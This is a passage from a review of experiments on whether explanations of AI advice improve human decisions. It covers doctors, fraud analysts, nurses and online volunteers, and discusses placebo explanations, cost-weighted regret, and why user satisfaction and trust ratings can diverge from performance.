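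That prediction is less certain than it sounds, because Guo and colleagues say explanations help mainly by getting people to notice what is in the case. Bansal and colleagues chose unambiguous reviews, so a careful reader should have got nearly all of them right, but people who saw the AI's answer and confidence on the beer reviews scored 89%. An explanation that made them read more carefully could have added up to 11 points. The explanations in the study did not do this, but a low score for the information in an explanation cannot rule out such a gain in advance.

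### Ruling out a pointless trial

A trial with working doctors is slow and expensive, and this framework can sometimes show beforehand that it isn't worth running. To check, the hospital needs past cases with known outcomes and a sample of decisions that its doctors made without the explanation. If the benchmark is barely above the baseline, knowing more about individual patients hardly improves the decision, and the hospital should test explanations on some other task. If the doctors already score close to the benchmark, an explanation of the same information can't improve their decisions much, though it might save them time.

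Doctors who score below the baseline are an exception, because they could gain more than the theoretic value. For instance, they may biopsy so many patients that they would do better to biopsy nobody. Guo and colleagues regard scores this low as a sign of a badly designed task, because telling people how common the disease is might be enough to raise them. A large gap between the doctors and the benchmark shows only that a trial is worth considering.

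The check's reliability depends on its data. Hospitals often learn whether a patient had the disease only if someone did a biopsy, so their records may contain little information about whether the patients sent home had it. Images and text are also difficult because each X-ray, for example, is different. A naive calculation would treat each one as a unique signal that reveals the right answer, making the benchmark look perfect. Guo and colleagues therefore group similar cases and check the result on cases they held back. Grouping discards detail that a doctor can see, so the estimated benchmark may be lower than what a doctor could achieve. A low estimate for X-rays could mean either that there is little room for improvement or that the grouping was too coarse.

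The hospital must also agree on the utility, and doctors may weigh a missed disease differently in young and old patients. Guo and colleagues suggest calculating the value for every risk threshold at which a doctor might switch from one action to the other, and taking the worst case. This is very demanding, because the risk groups in the biopsy example have no value if the threshold is above 60% or below 10%, where every patient gets the same treatment. It seems more useful to ask doctors which thresholds they consider reasonable and calculate the value only for those.

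Finally, the benchmark must account for information that users have and the model lacks. For example, a doctor may notice that a patient looks frail. If the model's inputs don't include frailty, a benchmark based only on those inputs would be too low. To test for this, Guo and colleagues add the doctors' decisions to the ideal agent's information. If the agent's score rises, the doctors have extra information, and the higher score becomes the benchmark. It may still be too low, because a yes-or-no decision reveals only a little of what a doctor knows.

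### When an experiment cannot show that people are biased

Many experiments on AI advice conclude that people are biased or rely on the AI too much. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) argues that such a conclusion requires a well-defined decision task. Participants must know the possible actions and states, how the researchers will score them, and enough about the probabilities for an ideal agent to work out the best choice. The researchers should then judge participants against that choice, not against what happened afterwards.

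Their main example is an imaginary study of flight bookings. Participants see details of 20 flights and an AI's prediction of whether each will be delayed. They know that the AI is right 80% of the time and that each wrong decision costs them 50 cents, but not how common delays are. The display shows a percentage labelled "the model's confidence" but doesn't define it precisely. Participants who also see a feature attribution follow wrong advice more often, and the study's researchers conclude that explanations cause overreliance. But participants didn't have enough information to work out the best decision, so the result does not show that they used their information badly.

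Hullman and colleagues reviewed 46 experiments on AI-assisted decisions, published between 2018 and 2021. Thirty-nine used tasks that fit their definition, and all 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 gave participants enough information to identify the best decision, and 3 of those did so only for some groups. Only 7 of the 39 analysed the decisions with the scoring rule that determined participants' pay. A common fault was to tell participants how accurate the AI was in general and then show them cases on which its accuracy was different. Researchers who add AI errors to a test create the same mismatch if they quote the AI's usual accuracy.

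This standard is hard to apply to professionals because they draw on years of experience that no experimenter can specify. Hullman and colleagues suggest recording each person's own judgement before showing the AI's, then treating the task as a choice between the two. But this answer-first protocol itself changes how much people rely on the AI.

If radiologists randomly assigned to see explanations miss more tumours than those assigned not to see them, the explanations caused the difference, and the hospital has a reason to remove them. The critique does not affect this conclusion, which holds whether or not the radiologists made good use of what they knew.

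## Does the explanation add anything to the AI's answer alone?

Experimenters can attribute better decisions to an explanation only if the comparison group sees the same AI answers without the explanation. Many studies, including an influential one in anaesthesia, instead compare an AI and its explanations with no AI.

*Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery* (Lundberg, Nair and colleagues, 2017; journal version 2018) presented Prescience, a system that predicts the risk of hypoxaemia, a dangerous fall in the oxygen level of a patient's blood. Prescience shows this risk as a multiple of the normal risk, with a feature attribution. One example display shows a risk of 2.4 times normal and lists the patient's body mass index, pulse and volume of air per breath as the main factors.

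Five anaesthetists looked at recorded data from past operations and estimated the risk of hypoxaemia, with Prescience's help in about half of the cases. The researchers scored these estimates by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a case in which hypoxaemia followed received a higher risk estimate than one in which it didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

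| Task: predict hypoxaemia | Doctors alone | Doctors with risk figure and explanation | Prescience alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| At any time in the operation | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| In the next five minutes | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

The doctors improved a great deal, but none of them saw the risk figure without the explanation. A doctor who ignored the explanation and copied the figure would have scored 0.83 and 0.81, so the figure could account for the whole improvement. On the first task, the explanation raised doctors' scores by 0.04 if they would have scored 0.72 with the figure alone, but lowered them by 0.04 if they would have scored 0.80. The second possibility is realistic, because Lundberg and colleagues found that doctors who moved their estimates away from Prescience's were more likely to be wrong than right. An explanation that encouraged doctors to move away from the figure would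 have made their estimates worse.

The newer *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025) has the same gap. In this trial, 167 security analysts each classified 25 emails as malicious or harmless. One group received the AI's verdicts with its written justifications, so the trial can measure only their joint effect.

### The comparisons an experiment needs

To isolate what an explanation contributes, an experimenter needs at least four versions of the display, or arms: the case data only, the data with the AI's answer, the answer with an explanation, and the answer with a placebo explanation. A placebo explanation has the format of a real one, but its content is random or irrelevant.

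| Comparison | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| AI answer against data only | The effect of the answer |
| Answer with explanation against answer alone | The effect of adding the explanation to the display |
| Real explanation against placebo | The effect of the explanation's content |

Leaving out the answer-only arm can greatly exaggerate an explanation's benefit. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. In one of these, 35 neurosurgeons scored 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's answer and 88.5% with the answer and an explanation. If the study had compared only the first and last scores, readers could have credited the explanation with the full gain of six percentage points, although the answer alone accounted for 5.2.

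The placebo is necessary because any extra content on a screen can change what people do. It takes time to read, and it may prompt a second look at the case or make the AI seem more thorough. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which placebo explanations strongly increased people's agreement with an AI, compared with no explanation. Random highlighting had a similar effect in Lai and Tan's hotel-review experiment. If a real explanation does no better than a placebo, a plain reminder to check the case might work just as well.

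The experiment needs to compare the real explanation with no explanation as well as with a placebo. A nonsense explanation may distract people or make them doubt good advice, so a real one could outperform it and still be no better than the AI's answer alone.

### Fraud analysts with and without explanations

Two experiments with professional fraud analysts show how much the choice of study arms and measures matters. Both used an online retailer's working AI, which scores each purchase for fraud risk and leaves uncertain cases to human analysts. In *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021), three experienced analysts approved or declined 1,300 past purchases whose true status was known.

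The analysts first saw only the details of each purchase, then the details with the AI's score. In the last stage they also saw the six inputs that had affected the score most, shown in red if they raised it and green if they lowered it. The lists came from three common methods of calculating feature attributions (LIME, TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter). The methods often listed different inputs for the same score, and LIME and TreeInterpreter had less than a quarter of their listed inputs in common.

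| Display | Purchases | Accuracy | Average time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 200 | 62.0% | 59.5 |
| Data and score | 200 | 51.0% | 44.6 |
| Score and LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 50.3 |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 43.0 |
| Score and TreeSHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 45.7 |

Half of the purchases were fraudulent, so random guessing would have been 50% accurate, and analysts who saw the AI's score did hardly better. The explanations recovered between half and four fifths of the accuracy that analysts lost when they were shown the score. Jesus and colleagues present this as an improvement, and Amarasinghe and colleagues, who ran the second experiment, mistakenly call it statistically significant. The original tests found no significant difference in accuracy between any explanation and the score alone.

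The finding that analysts did best with no AI also depends on the artificial fraud rate. Only about 15% of the purchases that reach human reviewers are fraudulent. If the analysts had caught the same share of frauds and blocked the same share of honest customers at this lower rate, they would have been most accurate with the explanations, at about 78% to 80%, compared with about 77% with data only and 72% with the score.

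### The price of a mistake

Accuracy doesn't reflect what each mistake costs, so Amarasinghe and colleagues measured percent dollar regret, the share of attainable revenue that analysts lose through their mistakes. They estimated the values needed to calculate it from the retailer's records and conversations with the analysts.

Approving an honest $100 purchase earns the retailer $100 now and, on average, another $300 from the same customer later, so it is worth $400. If an analyst blocks the purchase, the customer may pay another way, so the retailer has only a 50% chance of losing the sale. It also has a 10% chance of losing the customer's later business. The expected loss is 0.5 × $100 + 0.1 × $300 = $80.

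Blocking a fraudulent purchase neither earns nor loses anything. Approving a $100 fraudulent purchase costs $300, which covers the goods, the card company's charges, possible penalties and the risk of attracting more fraud. Approving one fraudulent purchase therefore costs as much as blocking 3.75 legitimate purchases of the same size.

In general terms:

percent dollar regret = [sum of (β + δλ)v over honest purchases blocked + sum of αv over frauds approved] ÷ [sum of (1 + λ)v over all honest purchases]

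Here v is the price, λ is the customer's later business as a multiple of the price (3), β is the chance of losing the sale (0.5), δ is the chance of losing the customer (0.1), and α is the cost of a missed fraud as a multiple of the price.

Both published versions of the paper give α as −3, which is the wrong sign for this formula. The top of the fraction adds up losses, and a missed fraud is a loss, so α has to be +3. With −3, every missed $100 fraud would count as a $300 gain. The mistake seems to be only in the printed value. The reported regret for analysts who saw only the AI's score is 8.9%. If every purchase had the same price, their error rates would give a regret of about 9.1% with +3 and −4.3% with −3.

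One analyst can easily be more accurate than another and still have higher regret. Suppose that 15 of 100 purchases, each for $100, are fraudulent, and the attainable revenue is 85 × $400 = $34,000. An analyst who blocks ten honest customers and misses eight frauds is 82% accurate and loses $3,200, a regret of 9.4%. An analyst who blocks four honest customers and misses ten frauds is 86% accurate but loses $3,320, a regret of 9.8%. Approving every purchase would be 85% accurate and lose $4,500, a regret of 13.2%.

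### Seven displays

The second experiment used the same AI and the same three analysts, with purchases they had not seen before. Amarasinghe and colleagues kept the real fraud rate of 15% and restored the analysts' usual third option, escalating a suspicious purchase to a senior colleague. They counted every escalated purchase as correctly decided but added ten minutes to its decision time.

The analysts reviewed 500 purchases with each of seven displays. Two of the displays showed placebo explanations. One looked plausible but listed inputs chosen at random from those the AI uses. The other listed true but useless facts, such as the last two digits of the card number. The researchers assigned the red and green colours in both placebos at random.

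| Display | Percent dollar regret | Average time (seconds) | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5 | 79.2 | 76.6% | 48.6% | 5.9% |
| Data and score | 8.9 | 51.3 | 82.2% | 49.3% | 2.2% |
| Score and TreeSHAP | 9.7 | 67.3 | 81.9% | 38.4% | 3.2% |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0 | 65.6 | 80.9% | 40.5% | 2.8% |
| Score and LIME | 11.6 | 57.7 | 83.2% | 38.7% | 2.6% |
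| Score and random inputs | 9.0 | 56.3 | 82.7% | 38.7% | 1.2% |
| Score and irrelevant facts | 9.7 | 62.2 | 81.2% | 29.9% | 1.6% |

The AI's score cut the average time from 79 to 51 seconds. Fewer escalations account for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved, since each escalation takes ten minutes and the rate fell from 5.9% to 2.2%. The score also raised accuracy significantly, mainly because the analysts blocked fewer honest customers. Regret hardly changed, because they caught no more fraud than before, and blocking an honest customer costs less than missing a fraud.

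Adding a real explanation to the score did not significantly change regret, accuracy or the escalation rate. It slowed the analysts by 16 seconds with TreeSHAP and 14 with TreeInterpreter, while the 6-second slowdown with LIME was not significant. Their confidence also rose. In the longer 2022 version of the paper, Amarasinghe and colleagues report that analysts were sure of 12% of their decisions with the data only, 24% with the score, and 27% to 36% with real explanations. Confidence and regret were both highest with LIME.

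Regret with the placebos was about the same as with the score alone or with real explanations. The analysts noticed that something was wrong, since they rated the information as much poorer and their confidence fell back to roughly its level with the score alone. Excluding the ten minutes added for each escalation, every list, real or placebo, lengthened the average decision by between 4 and 15 seconds, so the delay seems to come mostly from having any list on the screen.

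### How far to trust the fraud result

The researchers had only three analysts, so they randomly assigned purchases, rather than analysts, to the different displays. A statistical model that allowed for differences between the analysts gave almost the same effects on time. These three were the only analysts available for that system, so the result describes the retailer's own team fairly well but is much weaker evidence of how other analysts would respond.

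The order of the displays is a more serious problem. The analysts started with only the data, then got the score, then TreeSHAP, then the other explanations, and finally a mix of the two placebos. Practice alone could have made them faster in the second stage, so the experiment may overstate the time saved by the score. Practice would also have made them faster with the explanations, but they slowed down, so it is unlikely to explain the delay. Unfamiliarity may explain part of it, though, especially for TreeSHAP.

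Practice may also have raised confidence, but it cannot be the whole reason, because confidence dropped when the placebos replaced the real explanations. An experimenter can reduce these doubts by varying the order of the conditions between participants. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) did this with 48 online volunteers, who made parole decisions unaided, with an AI's recommendation, and with the recommendation and an explanation.

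The researchers treated differences as significant at the 0.10 level, so one in ten comparisons between identical displays would appear significant by chance. They calculated that the experiment had about a 70% chance of detecting a slowdown as large as the one they saw. They gave no such figure for regret, which matters more and is harder to estimate because it depends heavily on a few missed frauds.

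Analysts saw only about 75 fraudulent purchases with each display. They caught 49% of frauds with the score alone and about 39% with real explanations, a difference that was not significant. A rough 95% interval for the change, which treats each purchase as independent, runs from a fall of 23 percentage points to a rise of 3. A large improvement therefore looks unlikely for these analysts, but the explanations could have made them considerably worse at catching fraud. Varying the assumed costs within reasonable ranges did not produce a significant difference in regret, but this check does not make up for the small number of frauds. To show that explanations make no practical difference, researchers would need an equivalence test, for which they set beforehand the largest difference they would consider negligible.

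The analysts also had no feedback on their decisions. In their normal work they regularly find out which purchases they got wrong, and this might help them learn when to heed an explanation. In interviews, they asked for information on how accurate similar past explanations had been. At least some of them seem to have checked the listed facts more carefully than they would at work, which may have inflated the delay. They also saw only purchases the AI was uncertain about, and explanations might be clearer and more useful where it gives very high or very low scores.

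The best-supported result is that the AI's score made the analysts faster, which happened in both experiments. The second experiment also gives fairly convincing evidence that real explanations slowed the analysts down, and that confidence rose without any detectable improvement in decisions. The claim that real explanations are no better than placebos is weaker, because the experiment was too small to detect modest differences between them.

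Neither the first experiment nor the more realistic second one found a significant gain in accuracy from adding explanations to the score. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore overstate the contrast when they say that the second design led to a drastically different conclusion about explanations. The score itself did have opposite effects, lowering accuracy by 11 points in the first experiment and raising it by almost 6 in the second. The researchers suggest that analysts who expect fraud to be rare may do badly when half the purchases are fraudulent. This is plausible, but they changed several things at once, so we can't tell from the two experiments which change was responsible.

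### Checks and placebo tests in other settings

Two members of the second fraud team describe a further check in *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023). Researchers trained software to identify fraud from the information an analyst would see, with or without an explanation. The results agreed with the negative finding. This was not an independent replication, because it involved the same company and some of the same people. Software that looks for patterns may also miss ways an explanation helps a person.

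Chen and Talwalkar found something similar in a simplified version of another job, matching scientific papers with suitable reviewers. Volunteers who saw highlights from standard explanation methods made significantly worse decisions than those who saw only the AI's score, although most thought the highlights helped. Volunteers who instead saw highlights of similar passages in the paper and the reviewer's profile made better decisions than both groups. Those highlights gave information about the case rather than the AI's reasoning, so an organisation testing an explanation should also consider an arm that uses the same screen space for useful facts about the case.

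Medical studies have also used placebo controls. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) compared the insulin doses doctors chose when they had no AI, the AI's recommended dose, or that dose plus an explanation. For ten cases, it also paired the recommendation with a shuffled, faulty explanation. Junior doctors chose doses significantly more accurately with the explained system, while senior doctors' accuracy hardly changed. Results from experienced fraud analysts may therefore not apply to beginners, who have more to gain from both the answer and the explanation.

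The best result for real explanations against a placebo comes from a chess experiment. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) recruited online workers to solve practice puzzles. When a worker chose a wrong move, an assistant recommended the right one. One group saw only the move, and another also saw a placebo, an empty remark such as "This move is the most advantageous." A third group was told the tactic behind the move, for instance that a pawn was attacking the king and a rook at once. Everyone then solved new puzzles without help, and the researchers scored them on speed and number of moves.

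| Explanation during practice | Score in practice | Score in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.110 |
| Placebo | 0.130 | 0.102 |
| Real | 0.126 | 0.129 |

In the test, people who had seen real explanations did significantly better than those who had seen placebos, but not significantly better than those who had seen none. A study with only the placebo as a control would have made the explanations look more clearly useful than they were. However, the placebo group did face the same interruptions as the group with real explanations, while people who saw no explanations had fewer, because each explanation temporarily blurred the rest of the screen.

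The benefit also differs in kind from the one the fraud analysts needed. People wrote the chess explanations to teach a tactic, and the test measured what players had learned, with no AI advice to accept or reject. The researchers kept only 208 of 371 test attempts, discarding the rest as incomplete, too slow or careless. If the type of explanation affected who gave up, these exclusions could have distorted the comparison.

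Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, ran a placebo test in which two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, stood in for human readers and answered questions about forecasts of a household's electricity use. The models were right 45.0% of the time without a written explanation, 47.9% with the real one and 45.8% with one taken from a different forecast. Both kinds of explanation raised the models' stated confidence. The fraud analysts showed a similar pattern, except that their confidence fell when the explanations stopped making sense.

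## Do people decide better with explanations that satisfy them?

The fraud analysts felt surer of their decisions when they saw real explanations, although the decisions did not measurably improve. If the retailer had only asked how confident they felt, it would have kept the explanations. Many researchers ask little else, because a questionnaire takes minutes and they don't need to know the right decision in each case. Satisfaction and performance are sometimes correlated, but people have also preferred displays that led them to make more mistakes, and have rated empty explanations as highly as useful ones.

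### What the questionnaires ask

Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, define explanation satisfaction as how far users feel that they understand the system. Their Explanation Satisfaction Scale has eight statements, which users rate from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement) after working with the system. Three of them are:

- "From the explanation, I understand how the software works."
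- "This explanation of how the software works has sufficient detail."
- "This explanation lets me judge when I should trust and not trust the software."

The last statement records only a belief, even though it sounds like a measure of appropriate reliance. A doctor can sincerely agree with it and still adopt a dangerous dose.

To check the scale, the researchers asked 35 people at a meeting on explainable AI whether each statement was essential, useful or unnecessary for measuring satisfaction. They found that answers were consistent across statements. Eight students and junior researchers then rated good and bad explanations of cruise control, hurricane forecasts and phone directions. The bad explanations were sparse, with irrelevant details and some errors. The good ones scored 42.75 on average and the bad ones 30.00, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical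 significance. The published scale has a maximum of 40, so the volunteers who gave the 42.75 average must have used a different version or scoring method.

None of these checks involved a decision. Hoffman and colleagues hypothesize that satisfying explanations improve performance. Their later journal article, *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), also treats satisfaction and performance as separate measures.

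Trust questionnaires have the same limitation. One of the most widely used, published by Jian and colleagues in 2000, includes the statements "I am wary of the system" and "The system is dependable." Another, by Madsen and Gregor, includes "When the system gives unusual advice I am confident that the advice is correct." A doctor who strongly agreed with this statement would score high on trust but would be unlikely to question an unusual dose.

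Asking people to rate more qualities of an explanation may not help much, because their ratings may reflect one general impression. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) compared ratings of explanations in 30 scenarios. Explanations that people found satisfying also tended to get high ratings for feasibility, consistency, completeness and trust.

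*Beyond Satisfaction*, by the team behind the chess experiment, tested whether ratings can distinguish a real explanation from a placebo. Its 189 online participants chose the age at which each of a series of imaginary Americans should claim Social Security, the state pension, to receive the most money. In ten practice cases, they chose an age and then saw the best one. A third of the participants also read a real explanation of the answer, and another third read a placebo that added no information. Everyone then did ten new cases without help.

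People who had seen real explanations made significantly smaller errors in the test than people who had seen placebos, but the two groups were equally satisfied. Both groups rated their satisfaction after the test, which had shown them their error in every case. People who had seen real explanations also earned significantly higher bonuses for accuracy than people who had seen none, but the reduction in their average error was not quite significant. Like the chess experiment, this one tested what people had learned, not how well they judge an AI's advice.

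### Who is judging the explanation?

The opinions of people other than end users also count. Domain experts may rate whether an explanation is plausible, managers decide whether to buy the system, and auditors or regulators may have to approve it.

| Evaluator | What they are well placed to judge | What their opinion cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| End users | Whether they notice the explanation, can read it and want it | Whether they would have decided differently without it, or which errors they missed |
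| Domain experts | Whether the stated reasons fit what the field knows | Whether the model used those reasons, or how a hurried colleague would respond |
| Buyers | Cost, fit with existing systems, staff demand | How often staff will follow wrong advice in daily work |
| Auditors and regulators | Documents, test results, decision records | How users behave, unless someone has measured it |

Hoffman and colleagues provide a yes-or-no checklist for experts who did not create the explanation. Its questions are nearly the same as those on the satisfaction scale, so it has much the same weakness. Hoffman and colleagues also suggest that adoption may be the most powerful and direct way to evaluate a system, but concede that shallow explanations may persuade many users to adopt it. Auditors can do better than any of these groups if they demand a controlled comparison of users' decisions. They learn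 nothing about an explanation's effect if they only check that it is on the screen.

### Two ways to explain a meal

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reports the experiment that did most to distinguish satisfaction from performance. It compared two explanations from a simulated AI that judged whether the fat content of a photographed meal was above a given percentage. One explanation showed four meals that the AI considered similar, and the other listed the main ingredients it had recognised. The AI was right 75% of the time.

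In the first test, 183 online participants saw the explanation and the meal's true fat content, and predicted what the AI would decide. This was a proxy task, a simplified substitute for the real one. In the second test, 102 other people judged the fat content themselves. Eighteen had no AI, 19 saw only its answers, and 65 saw its answers with explanations. Those 65 saw two kinds of explanation, each for half of the questions.

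| Measure | Similar meals | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy task: correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Proxy task: people who preferred this AI | 62% | 38% |
| Real task: people who preferred this AI | 37% | 63% |
| Real task: people who trusted this AI more | 35% | 65% |
| Real task: correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Real task: correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

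How well people predicted the AI's answers did not show that one explanation would be better for catching errors. People preferred similar meals in that proxy task, but preferred the ingredient list when they had to make the decision themselves. A designer who followed the second preference would have chosen the explanation with which people accepted more of the AI's mistakes. Calculated from the rates in the table, d′, which measures how well people told right advice from wrong, was about 1.10 with similar meals and 0.83 with ingredients.

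Each person saw only about three wrong recommendations with each kind of explanation, but Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results. They suggest that the proxy task misleads because people have to study the explanation to do it. People making a real decision can ignore the explanation or only glance at it.

Ratings did match performance when explanations were compared with no explanations. People who saw explanations trusted the AI more and found it more helpful than people who saw only its answers, and they were also more accurate (74% against 68%). The evidence for this gain in accuracy is weaker than the published statistics suggest, because the analysis treated each person's 24 answers as independent and only 19 people saw the AI's answers without explanations. Even with explanations, participants were no more accurate than if they had always copied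 the AI.

Preferences also changed when the researchers asked 11 people to do the real task in person while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the similar meals, as most people had in the proxy task. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that talking about the explanations made people pay more attention to them. If so, interviews and think-aloud sessions may show which explanations people like when they study them, and these can differ from the ones they like at work.

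### Displays that sailors wanted

Designers of cockpits and control rooms met this problem decades earlier. Andre and Wickens described it in the title of a 1995 article, *When Users Want What's Not Best for Them*. Bailey (1993) had already argued that designers should separate what users prefer from how well they perform, and that only performance tests can ensure that people will perform acceptably.

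Smallman and St. John (2005), in *Naive Realism*, describe research for the US Navy in which users liked small, realistic three-dimensional icons of ships and aircraft and expected to do better with them than with abstract military symbols. In tests of naming, memory and visual search, they consistently did better with the symbols. Many real aircraft look alike, so realistic icons do too, whereas the symbols were designed to be easy to tell apart.

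Another study tested ways to help users notice changes on a busy display. An instant replay was worse than no help because users missed new changes while they watched old ones, yet many participants and many of the researchers' colleagues had expected it to be useful. A plain table of recent changes worked far better and had eliminated missed changes in earlier work, but users had underestimated how much it would help. These displays did not explain an AI's output, so the study is only indirect evidence about explanation interfaces. It does show that professional experience does not reliably correct misjudgements about which displays help.

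### Nurses and their schedules

An explanation can also draw attention away from the evidence a user needs to check. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, tested a prototype that helps hospital wards assign nurses to shifts. The system forecasts how much care patients will need and how many staff will be absent, then suggests schedule changes, such as giving a nurse a day off because a shift has too many staff.

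Under each suggestion is a very short explanation, such as "reduction of overstaffing". The software scores schedules by adding up penalties for problems, and the explanation names the penalty that the change would reduce most, so it is a fairly faithful account of why the software suggested the change.

Sixteen hospital staff took part: 12 ward managers or assistant managers and four nurses. Each accepted or declined six suggestions with explanations and six without, with the order of the two versions randomised. They thought aloud and wore eye-tracking glasses.

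| Measure | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions accepted, out of 6 | 4.44 | 4.50 |
| Confidence in decisions, out of 7 | 5.69 | 5.75 |
| Score on the trust questionnaire | 5.35 | 5.32 |
| Score on the explainability questionnaire | 5.25 | 5.28 |
| Median share of viewing time on the suggestions | 18.8% | 23.7% |
| Median share of viewing time on the schedule | 71.2% | 63.5% |

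Only the two differences in viewing time were significant. In the interviews and think-aloud comments, however, people valued the explanations. Of 49 remarks about why the system gave its outputs, 32 were positive and four were negative. Eleven participants found the explanations of the suggestions meaningful and useful, and some said they were more willing to act on the advice. The questionnaires showed no such difference, so even the evidence of satisfaction depended on how the researchers asked.

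Rollwagen and colleagues think participants took the explanation as reassurance and read it instead of checking the schedule. That would be a safety problem, because planners have to check the schedule to see whether a change leaves a shift without the right staff. The Navy's replay tool similarly drew users' attention away from the live display.

The eye-tracking results fit this interpretation but do not prove it. Adding text to one part of a screen raises that part's share of viewing time even if people check everything else as carefully as before. Average time on the schedule fell from 124 to 104 seconds, but the researchers do not regard changes in absolute times as reliable. They counted how many suggestions people accepted but did not score whether those suggestions were good, so we don't know whether the participants' decisions got better or worse. With only 16 people, the study could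 easily have missed a modest change in acceptance or confidence.

### Why more trust is not a safety result

On average, explainability is only weakly correlated with users' trust in an AI, though many developers hope that explanations will increase that trust. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.20, so differences in explainability account for about 4% of the differences in trust. Their abstract calls this correlation moderate, but it is weak by the thresholds in the paper.

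An estimated 78% of the variation in the studies' results reflects real differences between them rather than chance. The reported figures imply that the true correlation in most settings lies between about zero and 0.38. The studies differed in their explanations, AI methods and ways of measuring trust, so the average is a poor guide to any particular interface.

Even a strong correlation would not show that explanations make people safer. Atf and Lewis distinguish trust, a person's attitude, from trustworthiness, a property of the system. An explanation that raises trust in an unreliable system makes harm more likely. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) states that explanations should raise trust only where it is justified.

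An explanation can help a doctor catch a dangerous dose only by making the doctor trust that recommendation less. An ideal explanation would raise trust in good advice and lower it in bad advice, so average trust might hardly change. A placebo explanation can raise average trust without helping anyone tell good advice from bad. *Beyond Satisfaction* describes a study by Eiband and colleagues in which placebo explanations increased trust in a system recommending healthy choices as much as real explanations did.

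Trust questionnaires are more informative if researchers use them repeatedly, as Hoffman and colleagues recommend. Researchers who ask about trust after each piece of advice can check whether people trust correct advice more than wrong advice, but they still need to record what people decide.

### Why people like explanations that don't help

People may mistake an explanation's ease of reading, which psychologists call processing fluency, for quality. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) describes an experiment by Lage and colleagues in which people found more complex explanations less satisfying. Similarly, people in the proxy task about meals preferred the explanation they found less demanding. A simple explanation can be better, especially under time pressure, but a satisfaction score doesn't show whether it is simple because it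 is clear or because it leaves out the difficult part.

Another cause is the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to think they understand how something works until they have to explain it. *Beyond Satisfaction* summarises work by Chromik and colleagues, who found a similar effect with explanations of individual AI decisions. Users, especially those without expertise in the subject, overestimated how well they understood the system. They rated their understanding lower after taking a test on it. Researchers could reduce this error by testing users before the questionnaire, although the Social Security participants rated placebos highly even after a test.

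People also like explanations that agree with what they already believe. The staff in the scheduling study particularly valued reasons that matched or extended their own knowledge. One person in the think-aloud study of meals decided that a cake was probably high in fat, saw that the AI and the similar meals it showed also suggested this, and agreed. This is sensible if the person's judgement is sound, but when a user and an AI make the same mistake, a familiar-sounding reason will tend to confirm it. Expert ratings of plausibility have the same weakness.

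Finally, someone can design an explanation to mislead. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people saw either truthful explanations that revealed a model's bias or misleading ones that hid it. People who saw the misleading explanations trusted the same model almost ten times as much. A company that repeatedly tests explanations and keeps whichever earns the most trust may select those that hide the system's faults, even if it doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

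### What satisfaction is good for

Satisfaction still matters, because an explanation can't help people who refuse to use it. Hoffman and colleagues write that developers of early medical diagnosis systems added explanations after finding that doctors would not accept a diagnosis on faith. Preferences may also predict whether people intend to pay attention to an AI and follow its advice. If a hospital has already shown that a system is safe and wants staff to adopt it, it has good reason to ask them what they like.

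Users' comments can also reveal faults that a count of correct decisions would miss. In the scheduling study, three participants did not notice the explanations, and others complained of too much text. Had researchers found no benefit and not asked users for comments, they might have blamed the content of explanations that some people had never read. Nine participants also wanted more explanation of the forecasts, such as why the system had singled out a particular day. Others wanted a system that considered colleagues' personal wishes, and one worried that managers might use the optimised schedules to justify cutting staff.

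Some versions of the prototype also showed the uncertainty of each forecast as a shaded band, which was wider on days when the forecast was less certain. Participants found the band confusing, and one asked what they were supposed to do with the uncertainty. Participants' average confidence fell from 5.00 out of 7 without the band to 3.94 with it. Lower confidence can be appropriate when a forecast is uncertain, but a comprehension test showed that many participants had misread the band. When asked which days were most or least uncertain, they often chose its highest or lowest point instead of its widest or narrowest part, even after reading a note that explained how to interpret it.

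## Do explanations help people reject unsafe advice?

The main safety argument for explanations concerns cases where an AI's advice is dangerous. Few such cases may occur in a hospital each year, and staff may recognise even fewer, so researchers create them using seeded errors. These are mistakes that researchers deliberately place in the AI's advice or explanation to see whether users catch them.

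### How to plant a dangerous recommendation

A team at Imperial College London used this method with 38 doctors in the intensive-care simulation. They counted only extreme overdoses and underdoses as unsafe advice. In one case, the AI recommended a very large increase in vasopressor for a patient who already had high blood pressure and whose heart valves were infected and leaking.

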